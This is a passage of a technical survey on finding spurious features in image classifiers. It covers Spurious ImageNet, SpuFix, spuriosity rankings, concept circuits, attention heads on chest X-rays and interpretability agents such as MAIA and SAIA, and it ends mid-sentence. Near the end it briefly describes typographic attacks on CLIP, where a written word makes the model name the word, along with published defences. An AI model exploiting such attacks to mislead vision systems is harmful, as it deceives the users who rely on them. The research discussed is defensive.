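Features without a location, such as gender or race, are harder to find because neither heatmaps nor amplified pictures can show them. Wang and colleagues partly solved this problem on CelebA, for a classifier that separates blond from brown hair. The heatmaps highlighted faces instead of hair, which is not very informative by itself. They then compared the pictures that activated a neuron most with those that activated it least. The first group looked racially uniform and the second showed the opposite, so the classifier may associate brown skin with brown hair. The known spurious feature in that dataset was gender, and Wang and colleagues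 believe that nobody had reported this one before. The comparison worked because people can see differences in skin colour between two groups of faces. A similar comparison might not reveal the signature that a hospital leaves across a whole X-ray, even to a radiologist.

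## Two expert labellers and real photographs: Spurious ImageNet

Inspecting neurons one at a time can waste effort, because several of a class's top neurons may respond to the same thing. For "hummingbird", the five neurons that Singla and Feizi's method selects respond to similar pictures, and none reveals the bird feeder in many of the training photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues found the feeder in the same network by examining combinations of neurons. They also tested the features they found on real photographs that show them without the object, such as a feeder with no bird.

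### What varies within a class

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to summarise data that has many numbers per item. If each picture is a point and its numbers are that point's coordinates, the pictures form a cloud. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, then the most spread-out direction at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are called the principal components.

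Neuhaus and colleagues run PCA separately on each class. For a picture $x$ and a class $k$, they list every neuron's contribution to the class score, $w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$, which gives 2,048 numbers, $\psi_k(x)$. They then subtract the class average $\bar{\psi}_k$. If $v_l$ is the direction of component $l$, that component's share of the class score is

$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_{j} v_{lj}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi_k(x) - \bar{\psi}_k,\; v_l \big\rangle$$

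The second factor measures how far the picture lies from the class average in this direction, and the first converts that distance into points of class score. The class score is the sum of the shares of all components and a constant that is the same for every picture.

Suppose a network had only two neurons, one for red plastic and one for glass bottles, and the class "hummingbird" had four training pictures. On average, the neurons contribute 3.0 and 2.5 points to the score. All the numbers are invented:

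| Picture | Red plastic | Glass bottle | Score | Share of component 1 | Share of component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a feeder | 4.7 | 4.4 | 9.1 | +3.5 | +0.1 |
| B, with a feeder | 5.3 | 3.6 | 8.9 | +3.5 | −0.1 |
| C, no feeder | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | −3.5 | +0.1 |
| D, no feeder | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 | −3.5 | −0.1 |

The two neurons rise and fall together, so the first component points along (0.8, 0.6). Picture A lies 2.5 units from the average in that direction, and the direction's coordinates add up to 1.4, so the component's share of A's score is 1.4 × 2.5 = 3.5. The second component, (−0.6, 0.8), captures the small remaining differences, and its share is 0.1. A's score is the average of 5.5 plus these two shares, or 9.1. A person who looked at the pictures with the highest share of component 1 would see feeders, and would need to make one judgement instead of two.

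PCA works well for features that only some of the pictures have. In the real data, the feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird pictures, and another 15% show part of one. Singla and Feizi's ranking by average contribution places features that most pictures share higher. PCA would miss a feature with the same strength in every picture of a class, because that feature would become part of the constant.

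### An image grown from grey

To show what a component responds to, software starts with a uniformly grey image and changes its pixels in 200 steps to raise $\alpha_l$, within a limit on the total change. This requires an adversarially trained network, as Singla and Feizi's amplified pictures did. Their pictures started as photographs that already contained the object and its surroundings, whereas anything recognisable in an image that started grey must come from the network. For one of the hummingbird components, the resulting image shows a feeder without a bird.

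The network then classifies the generated image. If it classifies the feeder as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feature is probably harmful. Neuhaus and colleagues generate an image for each of the 128 components with the largest variance and keep the ten whose images get the highest confidence for the class. Features that raise the score only slightly tend not to be kept.

For each of the ten, a person sees the generated image, the five training pictures with the highest $\alpha_l$, and a heatmap for each of these six images. The person marks the component as spurious if all of the following are true:

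- The generated image mainly shows something that does not belong to the class.
- The five training pictures consistently show the same thing.
- The heatmaps mostly highlight something other than the class object.

### Thirteen hours for 1,000 classes

A machine-learning researcher judged all the components in about 13 hours, or 45 seconds per class, and marked 337 as spurious. A second person checked these 337 and rejected 15, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes. Because the second person checked only the marked components, this step could not recover any spurious features the first person had overlooked among the other 9,663. Some oversights seem likely, since the first person spent only about 4.5 seconds on each component.

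Crowd workers needed about 310 hours to judge half as many neurons for Salient ImageNet. Most of this difference comes from using one expert instead of five crowd workers per question, and little of it from PCA. According to *Spuriosity Rankings*, one person with a suitable interface could judge a class's five neurons in 30 to 40 seconds, or all of ImageNet in 8 to 11 hours.

### Searching nine million photographs

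The generated images show only what one unusual network responds to. To find out whether real photographs of a feature alone can make other networks predict the class, Neuhaus and colleagues searched OpenImages, a public collection of nine million photographs. Software calculated $\alpha_l$ for every photograph and sorted the photographs by this value.

For a few features, they looked through the 625 highest-ranked photographs that the adversarially trained network had assigned to the class. They kept those that did not show the object but that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to the class. This left from 77 photographs for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car". All four classifiers labelled graffiti "freight car", eucalyptus leaves "koala", and bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

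Many of the 77 hummingbird photographs showed red flowers, which the feeders imitate. A component can therefore mix two features, and "bird feeder" is only an approximate name for this one. OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders, so the researchers had to find more photographs of them on Flickr, a photo-sharing site.

They then built a test set called Spurious ImageNet, which covers 100 of the 322 features, each from a different class, with 75 photographs per feature. For every photograph, at least two of the four classifiers had to predict the class, and two people had to agree that it showed the feature without the object. Because the photographs are whole, the test avoids the unnatural patches and telltale outlines of masked pictures.

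Neuhaus and colleagues do not report how long this took. At five seconds per judgement, two people would need a combined 21 hours or so for the 7,500 accepted photographs alone, and they also had to look at the rejected ones. Building the test set therefore probably took more work than finding the features. Other people can reuse the test set for any ImageNet classifier without labelling anything.

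### Subtracting a spurious component

Because the components' shares add up to the class score, software can also subtract the spurious ones. Neuhaus and colleagues call this correction SpuFix:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of components that people marked as spurious for class $k$. In the two-neuron example, the score of picture A would fall from 9.1 to 5.6. Pictures C and D would keep their scores, because SpuFix removes only positive shares.

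Another classifier has different neurons, so the software first has to find the matching direction in them. If $\tilde{\psi}_k$ is the list of contributions in the other classifier, this direction is

$$b_l \propto \sum_{s} \alpha_l(x_s)\,\big(\tilde{\psi}_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde{\psi}}_k\big)$$

where the sum runs over the training pictures of the class. Pictures with a prominent feeder get a large positive weight, so $b_l$ points towards whatever the other classifier adds to its score when a feeder is present. SpuFix needs no new labels or retraining, but it does need the classifier's penultimate layer.

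### Scoring classifiers on Spurious ImageNet

The score for each class is an AUC. For hummingbirds, this is the probability that a classifier assigns a higher probability to "hummingbird" for a random ImageNet test picture of a hummingbird than for a random photograph of a feeder alone. A classifier that ignores feeders should score close to 1. The table gives the mean over the 100 classes for some of the tested models, all from 2023 or earlier. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

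| Classifier | Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 (a transformer) | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
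| BEiT-L (a transformer) | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| ViT-L, trained with CLIP | Captioned pictures, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

Training on more pictures helped, possibly because flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus are classes of their own in ImageNet-21k, so a network has to learn to tell a flag from a flagpole. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious features are mainly a problem of the training set. The two ordinary ResNets complicate this conclusion, because they were trained on the same set but differ by 0.10, with the more accurate one doing worse.

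On the adversarially trained network, SpuFix improved the AUC for 95 of the 100 classes, which is good evidence that the components represent the features people saw in them. Before the correction, the AUC for "flagpole" was 0.279, meaning that the network usually gave a US flag without a pole a higher "flagpole" probability than it gave a flagpole. SpuFix raised the AUC to 0.819. It also lowered this network's ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points, partly because the network had relied on spurious features to classify images correctly in classes such as "puck", where the object is often not visible. Other classifiers lost almost no accuracy, but for most of them the AUC improved much less. *Corner Cases* adds that little is known about how well corrections like SpuFix work when the size and position of the object change.

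A model can have a high AUC for a class and still often give that label to photographs without the object. The ConvNeXt-L with extra training had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it gave that label to more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting with no quill. It was only slightly more confident when a quill was there. For "puck", its AUC was 0.69, and it gave the label to every photograph of ice hockey without a puck.

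### Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers

Every photograph in Spurious ImageNet had misled at least two of four classifiers, so the test set can't show how often an ordinary photograph of a feeder would cause a mistake. The selection may also make these four look worse than other models. All four are convolutional networks, so transformers could have an advantage if they make different mistakes. The features come from a single network, so the test leaves out any features that network didn't use.

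SpuFix has an additional advantage, because it subtracts the same quantity that the researchers used to rank the photographs. To check how much this mattered, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs for each of three features without using any model to choose them. They tested the adversarially trained network on these:

| Photographs | Wrong label | Number with this label | With SpuFix | Mean probability of this label | With SpuFix |
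|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird feeders | Hummingbird | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Buildings by canals | Gondola | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| US flags | Flagpole | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The network mislabelled 21 of the 30 photographs, so these features clearly harm it even without the selection. But thirty photographs of three features are a small sample, and this network is much less accurate than ordinary classifiers. A similar check on an ordinary classifier would be more informative about the models people use.

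### Components against neurons in the same network

To compare components with neurons fairly, Neuhaus and colleagues ran PCA on the network that Singla and Feizi had used. For each class, they took the top five components and the top five neurons, each with the five training pictures that activated it most. They then looked for pictures that appeared in more than one of the five sets.

The neurons' sets contained far more duplicates. Their three worst classes, "badger", "king snake" and "groom", each had 24 to 28 pairs of identical pictures, against 5 to 10 in the three worst classes for components. For "badger", three neurons had exactly the same five pictures. The other pictures were also more varied on average in the components' sets than in the neurons', by three measures of visual similarity.

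Duplicates add labour and take up places that other features could have had. Four of the "groom" neurons showed nearly the same thing. The crowd judged three of them spurious and one core, and three of the four verdicts were 3 votes to 2. The components for the same class revealed the bride, ceiling lights, and trees or bushes. For "English foxhound", two components revealed a white fence, which none of the neurons revealed. Components can also repeat each other, as these two did, because two directions at right angles may still respond to the same object.

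These classes are the most extreme, but the overall duplicate counts show the same pattern. Salient ImageNet also lists no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "koala" and "freight car".

In total, however, Singla and Feizi's method produced 630 spurious features in 357 classes, nearly twice as many as the 322 in 233 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues found. These totals can't show which method is more sensitive, because the crowd looked for any spurious feature and decided by majority, while Neuhaus and colleagues wanted only harmful ones and required both labellers to agree. They also inspected ten components per class instead of five neurons, in a different adversarially trained network. They believe PCA would find more features than the neurons under the crowd's looser rules, but they base this on the greater variety of the pictures, not on a count.

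### Keeping the object and losing the feature

Spurious ImageNet tests a classifier on pictures that contain the spurious feature but not the object. Spuriosity Rankings, by Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, allows the opposite test. It sorts the pictures of a class by how strongly the class's spurious neurons respond. The lowest-ranked pictures contain the object but lack the feature, like the otters on land. The researchers use these pictures as natural counterfactuals, which need no editing and contain no artefacts. They are less controlled than an artificial counterfactual image, because the animal and the rest of the photograph differ as well as the spurious feature.

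A classifier can pass one of these tests and fail the other. It might recognise a hummingbird anywhere and still label an empty feeder "hummingbird", or miss hummingbirds away from feeders without mistaking a feeder for one. SPIRE measures the same two problems separately, with its hallucination gap and recall gap.

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test pictures of each class. Across their 89 classifiers, accuracy was 10 to 30 percentage points lower on the lowest-ranked pictures. For a typical pair of classifiers, the class-by-class gaps correlated at 0.69.

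To close these gaps, the researchers retrained the last layer of five models on the 100 lowest-ranked training pictures of each class. This narrowed the gaps by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random pictures per class did not close the gaps. Retraining on pictures that the model had misclassified narrowed them only slightly and lowered accuracy more, so the ranking does more than pick out difficult pictures.

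The gap was negative in 15.7% of the classes. For example, classifiers did 54.2 points worse on "car wheel" pictures in which the car's body was prominent. Such conflicts between classes can easily arise because 63.8% of the spurious features are core features of some other class. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the highest-ranked pictures contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the lowest-ranked.

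Once people have judged the neurons, sorting the images takes no further labour and needs no outside photographs. However, the dataset must contain enough images of a class without its spurious feature. If nearly every picture of a puck shows an ice rink, even the lowest-ranked ones will show a rink.

### The same classes in chatbots

Hosseini and colleagues used the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet to test chatbots that accept pictures, including a model from 2026. They used ordinary ImageNet pictures and had GPT-4 propose the spurious features. For each class, they took 5,000 pictures without the object and asked the chatbots whether the object was there. They then compared the answers for the 50 pictures in which a detector was most confident of seeing the feature with those for the 50 in which it was least confident.

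| Chatbot | Wrongly answered yes, feature present | Wrongly answered yes, feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 18.4% | 1.0% |

These rates overstate the effect of a typical feature, because Hosseini and colleagues report only the feature with the largest gap for each class and model. For the same reason, they warn against using the rates to rank the chatbots, though the newest model is clearly affected too.

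In a further test, which Hosseini and colleagues describe as using Spurious ImageNet, warning three of the chatbots about misleading backgrounds did not help. When the spurious feature was present, the share of wrong "yes" answers rose from 9.5% to 16.4% for Qwen2-VL and from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA. Asking the models to describe the picture first reduced the shares to 4.0% and 5.6%, but it also made both models miss more objects in Hard ImageNet pictures that lacked the usual spurious feature. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on these pictures fell from 91.9% to 82.3%, and LLaVA's from 85.2% to 72.0%.

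## Flagging suspect features from a model's own activations

Salient ImageNet and Spurious ImageNet needed people to judge thousands of neurons or components. Other researchers have software search a network's activations for warning signs, so that a person only checks what it flags. Dammu and Shah (2023) proposed one such method in a NeurIPS workshop paper. They argue that earlier detectors either need too much annotation, such as the object outlines SPIRE requires, or are too restricted in what they can examine. Such restrictions are a particular problem for AI-generated pictures, which can contain things that fit no standard category.

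### Predicting where the classifier goes wrong

For each class, Dammu and Shah train a small extra model, called a surrogate, to predict which pictures the classifier gets wrong. Software then estimates how much each of the surrogate's inputs mattered and turns these estimates into a heatmap. It compares this heatmap with an ordinary one for the classifier's decision, and flags the picture if the two differ by more than a threshold. The method doesn't require anyone to mark pixels, but it does require each picture's true class, which is needed to identify the errors the surrogate learns from.

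A common way to make the ordinary heatmap comes from *Grad-CAM* (2016). For class $c$, the value at position $(i,j)$ is

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

where $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at that position and $\alpha^c_k$ is the average gradient of the class score for that channel. Importance values can take the place of $\alpha^c_k$ to give a heatmap of what separates the classifier's correct answers from its mistakes. Suppose the ordinary heatmap highlights a bird feeder and the other one highlights the hummingbird. The classifier's evidence then comes from one place while its success depends on another, which is a reason to look more closely.

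On three datasets, the method flagged 35–40% of the images. Dammu and Shah did not measure how many of these flags pointed to a real spurious feature. For a set of 1,000 images, a person would have to check 350 to 400. If only 50 of the 1,000 involved a spurious feature, at least six in seven flags would be false alarms.

The surrogates' reported accuracy of up to 99.93% isn't conclusive either. If a classifier is right about 99% of the pictures in a class, a surrogate that always predicts "right" is also 99% accurate. The share of the classifier's errors that the surrogate catches would be more informative.

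In some networks, a surrogate could itself use a shortcut. ResNet-50 averages each channel over the picture and then computes a weighted sum of the averages for each class. *Grad-CAM* proves that $\alpha^c_k$ is then proportional to the fixed weight between channel $k$ and class $c$, so it is the same for every picture that the network assigns to that class. If the surrogate's inputs depend on these values, they may reveal which class the network chose. When all the pictures belong to one class, knowing the chosen class is enough to tell whether the network was wrong.

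Like Barlow, the method needs errors to learn from. If every hummingbird in the dataset sat at a feeder, the feeder would cause no mistakes and would be mistaken for a core feature.

### One dataset, two explanations

Dammu and Shah argue that no method can separate causal patterns from spurious ones without human knowledge. Lin, Tan and colleagues prove a closely related result in *ZIN* (2022). In their example, each picture shows a handwritten 0 or 1 in one of two colours and is labelled 0 or 1. The pictures come in equal numbers from two sources, but nobody has recorded each picture's source.

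| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce exactly these shares:

- The shape determines the label, except that 25% of the labels are flipped at random. The colour then matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other, or 85% on average. Both match in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the pictures.
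- The colour determines the label, with 15% of the labels flipped. The shape matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other, or 75% on average. Both match in 0.85 × 0.75 = 63.75% of the pictures.

Colour is spurious under one process and shape under the other, but software that receives only the pictures and labels can't determine which process produced them. Lin and colleagues prove that any dataset of this general kind has such an alternative explanation.

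They also trained models on both versions of the digits. In the test pictures, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

| Training method | Receives the source of each picture | Test accuracy, shape determines the label | Test accuracy, colour determines the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
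| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

LfF gives more weight to pictures that a simple, biased model gets wrong, and EIIL uses an ordinary model to guess which pictures belong together. Both therefore rely on an assumption about what the first model will learn, and each fails on one version of the digits. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, many automatic detectors assume that a shortcut is easier to learn than the relevant features, and often also that some pictures lack the shortcut.

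IRM succeeds on both versions because it selects features whose relationship with the label is the same in both sources. The proof therefore supports a slightly weaker claim than Dammu and Shah's, that software needs extra information. Some of this information is easy to collect, such as when or where a camera took a picture. But someone still has to decide that a feature is suspect if its link to the label varies between times or places. Records of where the photographs came from can't determine whether the water in the waterbird example is spurious, because that depends on what the classifier is for.

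### Concepts and edges in a vision transformer

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026), Chen, Li and Peng claimed to discover spurious correlations without human annotation. Their method extracts "concept circuits" from vision transformers using a cross-layer transcoder, a tool that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues applied to language models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between the patches of a picture, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each patch separately. The transcoder learns to imitate the MLPs using a large set of units, of which only a few are active at a time. If $x^l$ is the input to the MLP in layer $l$, then

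$$z^l = \phi\big(W^l_{\text{enc}}\,x^l\big), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W^{l'\to l}_{\text{dec}}\,z^{l'}$$

Here $z^l$ lists the activations of the units, $\phi$ sets the small ones to zero, and $\hat{y}^l$ is the imitation of the MLP's output. Units from earlier layers also contribute to $\hat{y}^l$. Each unit is a "concept", and Chen, Li and Peng used 6,144 of them per layer. To find out what a concept means, a person looks at the pictures that activate it most.

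An edge measures how strongly one concept promotes a later one. For concepts $s$ and $t$, the raw weight is

$$w_{s\to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W^{s,l}_{\text{dec}},\; W^t_{\text{enc}} \Big\rangle$$

The sum is what $s$ adds to the layers between the two concepts, and $W^t_{\text{enc}}$ describes what $t$ responds to. The weight can be large even for two concepts that are hardly ever active together. To correct for this, the researchers multiply it by how often both are active:

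$$\hat{w}_{s\to t} = P(a_s > 0 \text{ and } a_t > 0)\; w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations. The concepts and these edges make up the global concept circuit, which stays the same for every picture.

The search for spurious features has two steps. For a class such as "freight car", software finds a target concept that strongly influences the class score. It then compares the edge from every other concept to this target with how often the two are active together in pictures of the class:

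| | Strong edge to the target | Weak edge to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Often active with the target | "Causal" | "Non-discriminative" |
| Rarely active with the target | Spurious | Not of interest |

### What counts as an unbiased environment

Chen, Li and Peng report results for two classes, using a transformer trained on ImageNet. The method identified graffiti as spurious for "freight car" and bird feeders as spurious for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both by having people inspect components. The agreement is encouraging, but two known examples aren't enough to tell how many other spurious features the method would miss or how many of its flags would be wrong. The paper also gives no numerical cut-offs for what counts as a strong edge or a rare concept.

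Spurious concepts should be rare in the "unbiased environment", which in practice consists of pictures of the class from ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome, all large collections of labelled photographs. Combining the three reduces the influence of any one collection. But the transformer was also trained on ImageNet, and the photographers who contributed to the other two may have had similar habits.

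Treating rare features as spurious works for the feeder, which most of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures lack. It would not work for the people in COCO's tennis photographs, who appear in nearly every picture with a racket. If the reference pictures have the same correlation, the method will label the person "causal". It could also wrongly flag a part of the object that is seldom visible, such as a bird's feet. A reference collection with many pictures of rackets lying on benches would help with the first problem, but somebody would have to know to include them.

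The formula may also make it harder to find the rare concepts that the search is looking for, because the reweighted edge includes the rate at which two concepts occur together and so shrinks when that rate is low. If graffiti occurs with the target 5% of the time and wheels 80% of the time, graffiti needs a raw weight 16 times as large to get an equally strong edge. The search should therefore work best for rare features with an exceptionally strong influence.

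### Do the circuits describe the network?

To test the edges, Chen, Li and Peng chose 50 ImageNet classes at random and replaced the activations of ten concepts per class with their averages. This removes whatever those concepts reveal about a particular picture. The table shows the resulting accuracy of three transformers for different ways of choosing the ten concepts. One of the transformers, DINO, learned from pictures without labels.

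| Concepts replaced | CLIP | DINO | Transformer trained on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Random | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Strongest reweighted edges | 22% | 62% | 44% |
| Strongest raw edges | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Most often active together | 50% | 72% | 62% |

The reweighted edges clearly identify concepts that matter, especially in CLIP. However, the concepts with strong reweighted edges may well be legitimate features such as wheels and wings, so this test provides little evidence about whether the method can pick out the spurious ones.

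A test on Waterbirds comes closer. The researchers traced which concepts CLIP used for individual pictures with land backgrounds and with water backgrounds. They assumed that concepts found in both sets described the birds, and replaced the rest with their averages. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell only from 98% to 95%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active concepts lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22%, so the choice of concepts evidently mattered.

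This is good evidence that the concepts can separate birds from backgrounds. But the researchers had to know that the background was the problem and which background each picture had. They also report no results for birds on water, so it is unclear whether the repair helped or harmed those groups.

Transcoders can also misrepresent how a network reaches its answer. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes a test on a tiny network built by hand to compute a logical formula in two steps. The transcoder reproduced every output perfectly but skipped the intermediate step, computing the answer directly from the inputs. Training rewards accurate outputs with few active units, and a single early unit that writes to many layers requires fewer active units than a chain does. The post also reports signs of this in language models.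 In a vision transformer, a skipped step could hide the concept through which a background affects the class.

Concept circuits remove the need to propose candidate features, which can save a lot of work, but they still depend on human knowledge for the choice of reference pictures and the rule that rare means spurious. They therefore don't refute Dammu and Shah. Chen, Li and Peng acknowledge as limitations that people need to interpret the concepts and that the circuits don't fully capture causal relationships.

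### An attention head that responds to text on X-rays

Transcoders imitate the MLPs and reflect attention only indirectly. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (October 2026), Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined attention directly, using ViT-Base. The model divides a picture into 196 patches and has 144 attention heads, several in each layer. Each head gives every patch a weight that determines how much information it takes from that patch. The weights add up to 1, so an even spread would give each patch about 0.5%.

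On a chest X-ray with text in the top-left corner, one attention head, L8H10, gave 34.6% of its weight to a single patch in that corner. No other head gave any patch more than 12.4%. The researchers then ran the network on 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection. For each, they divided the head's average weight on nine corner patches by its average weight on 36 central patches, which roughly cover the lungs. They called the 123 X-rays (62%) with a ratio above 2 "spurious". The mean ratio was 57.5 in this group and 0.77 in the others.

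The ratios are so high partly because the head gives the lungs almost no weight. In the 123 images, an average corner patch received 1.64% of the weight, so the nine together received about 15%. The 62% is the share of images in which the head favours the corner, and the share with text there may be different.

To check that the head was responding to the text, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered the corner with a uniform grey patch, but the head put even more weight on the patch. They then used software to fill the corner with texture from the surrounding image, which reduced the weight on the corner in 158 of the 200 X-rays. The weight on the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the "spurious" group and stayed about the same in the others. The head therefore responds to something in the corner, plausibly the text.

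The same head favoured the corner in 79% of 200 X-rays from an NIH collection. Two related transformers had heads that did so in 80% and 88% of the COVID-19 images. But the original network had learned from everyday photographs and had not yet been trained to diagnose anything, so the head can't have learned to respond to text as a sign of disease. It may respond to small areas of high contrast, which were more common in the corners of the "spurious" images.

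### Removing the head changes little

Muhumuza and Kalenzi separately tested whether a diagnosis depends on head L8H10. They switched it off in two classifiers that other people had trained on chest X-rays, and counted how many of the 200 predictions changed. In one classifier, they switched off two other heads at the same time.

| Classifier | Heads switched off | All images | "Spurious" images | Other images | p-value |
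|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five chest diagnoses | L8H10 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Pneumonia | L8H10 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| Five chest diagnoses | L8H10, L7H2 and L9H3 | 10.0% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that many parts of the network carry the information about the text, so removing a few has no visible effect. They describe the head as a danger that behavioural testing cannot find.

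A simpler explanation is that these classifiers didn't rely on the text. The two additional heads don't help rule this out, because the paper presents no evidence that they respond to text. The researchers selected them for their focused attention, but neither gave any patch more than about 9% of its attention. The test was also small. For the five-diagnosis classifier, six predictions changed among the 123 "spurious" images and four among the other 77, so the result is compatible with a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction.

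Removing the text from the X-rays and counting how many diagnoses changed would have been a more direct test. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had already made the edited images, but they report only how the head's attention changed, so it remains unclear whether the text is a spurious feature for these classifiers.

They also suggest that training on X-rays may reinforce the head's behaviour. After they retrained the whole network on 200 images, the share of "spurious" images rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, a difference of two images, while the mean ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2. This shows that the behaviour survived brief retraining, but not that it became stronger.

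In CLIP, heads that respond to text do affect the label. A word written in the picture can lead the model to name the word instead of the object, which is called a typographic attack. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds that attention heads supply the information about the word, and defends the model by setting the contributions of selected heads to zero. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) changes how much weight such heads give to different patches, which corrected the label in both of its example pictures. Redundancy doesn't always hide the effect of such heads, so the unchanged X-ray diagnoses aren't enough evidence of a hidden shortcut.

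## Language-model agents that propose and test features

When a test gives an ambiguous result, a person usually has to think of the next experiment, such as removing the text from the chest X-rays to see whether the diagnoses change. A language-model agent can do some of this work. It is a language model that writes and runs code, receives the results and chooses its next step. To examine an image classifier, the agent makes or edits pictures and compares the classifier's scores on them. The language model in LANCE never received these scores.

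### MAIA, an early agent

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent built on GPT-4V, a language model that accepts pictures as well as text. The model writes short Python programs that call a set of tools. One tool retrieves the 15 ImageNet pictures that most strongly activate a given neuron. Others generate pictures from text, edit them on instruction, or describe what several pictures have in common. A separate copy of GPT-4V writes these descriptions without access to the earlier experiments, which limits the influence of the agent's current hypothesis on them.

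The researchers tested MAIA on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise four dog breeds in computer-generated pictures. Each breed appeared with a certain type of background in the training pictures, but the test pictures paired breeds and backgrounds differently. MAIA examined 50 informative neurons and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed on any background. A new last layer using only these 22 reached 83.7% accuracy on the test pictures, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method. With balanced training data, which requires knowing the backgrounds, the statistical method reached 86.5%.

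Rott Shaham and colleagues still recommend human supervision of MAIA. The agent could favour evidence for a hypothesis it already had or draw conclusions from too few images, and its image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or none at all.

### SAIA checks its own conclusion

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a check to this design. Their agent, SAIA, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and needs only the classifier's scores, not its internals. For a given class, it works as follows:

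1. The agent retrieves the real pictures that score highest for the class.
2. It lists attributes that might explain the scores.
3. It generates or edits pictures to test each attribute, for example by changing the colour of a suit, and compares the scores.
4. It revises the list and runs more tests until it reaches a conclusion.
5. A separate language model writes 20 picture descriptions based on the conclusion, ten of the object with the attribute and ten of the object without it. An image generator turns them into pictures, and the classifier scores them.
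6. If the two groups' average scores are far enough apart, the agent stops. Otherwise it receives these pictures and their scores, along with ten high-scoring real pictures, and returns to step 2.

Most SAIA runs end after two to four rounds. The limit is ten, after which SAIA returns the conclusion that best matched the classifier. When a conclusion fails, the instructions attribute it to "a fellow scientist", which may make the agent more likely to reject it.

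In one run, the agent concluded that a teddy-bear classifier gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. Li and colleagues show some of the check's results on a poster. Three pictures expected to score high got 0.72, 0.78 and 0.41, and three expected to score low got 0.47, 0.47 and 0.44, so one bear in an educational setting scored lower than all three bears elsewhere. The agent noticed that bears scored highest when a child was interacting with them, and only moderately in educational settings without people. It narrowed its hypothesis to interaction with a child and began another round.

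The poster also gives a complete example for a suit classifier. The agent first concluded that the classifier preferred suits in corporate settings, but some suits in other places scored high and some in offices scored low. It then tested the viewing angle and the wearer's sex, and concluded that the classifier preferred suits on men. The example pictures in this round scored 0.65 to 0.75 in one group and 0.17 to 0.27 in the other, and the agent stopped.

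### 130 classifiers with a planted reliance

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known preferences, including one that prefers suits on men. No network had to learn these preferences. Each classifier combines a model that detects the object with a second model that checks for the attribute. For a bird classifier that relies on beaches, the score of picture $x$ is

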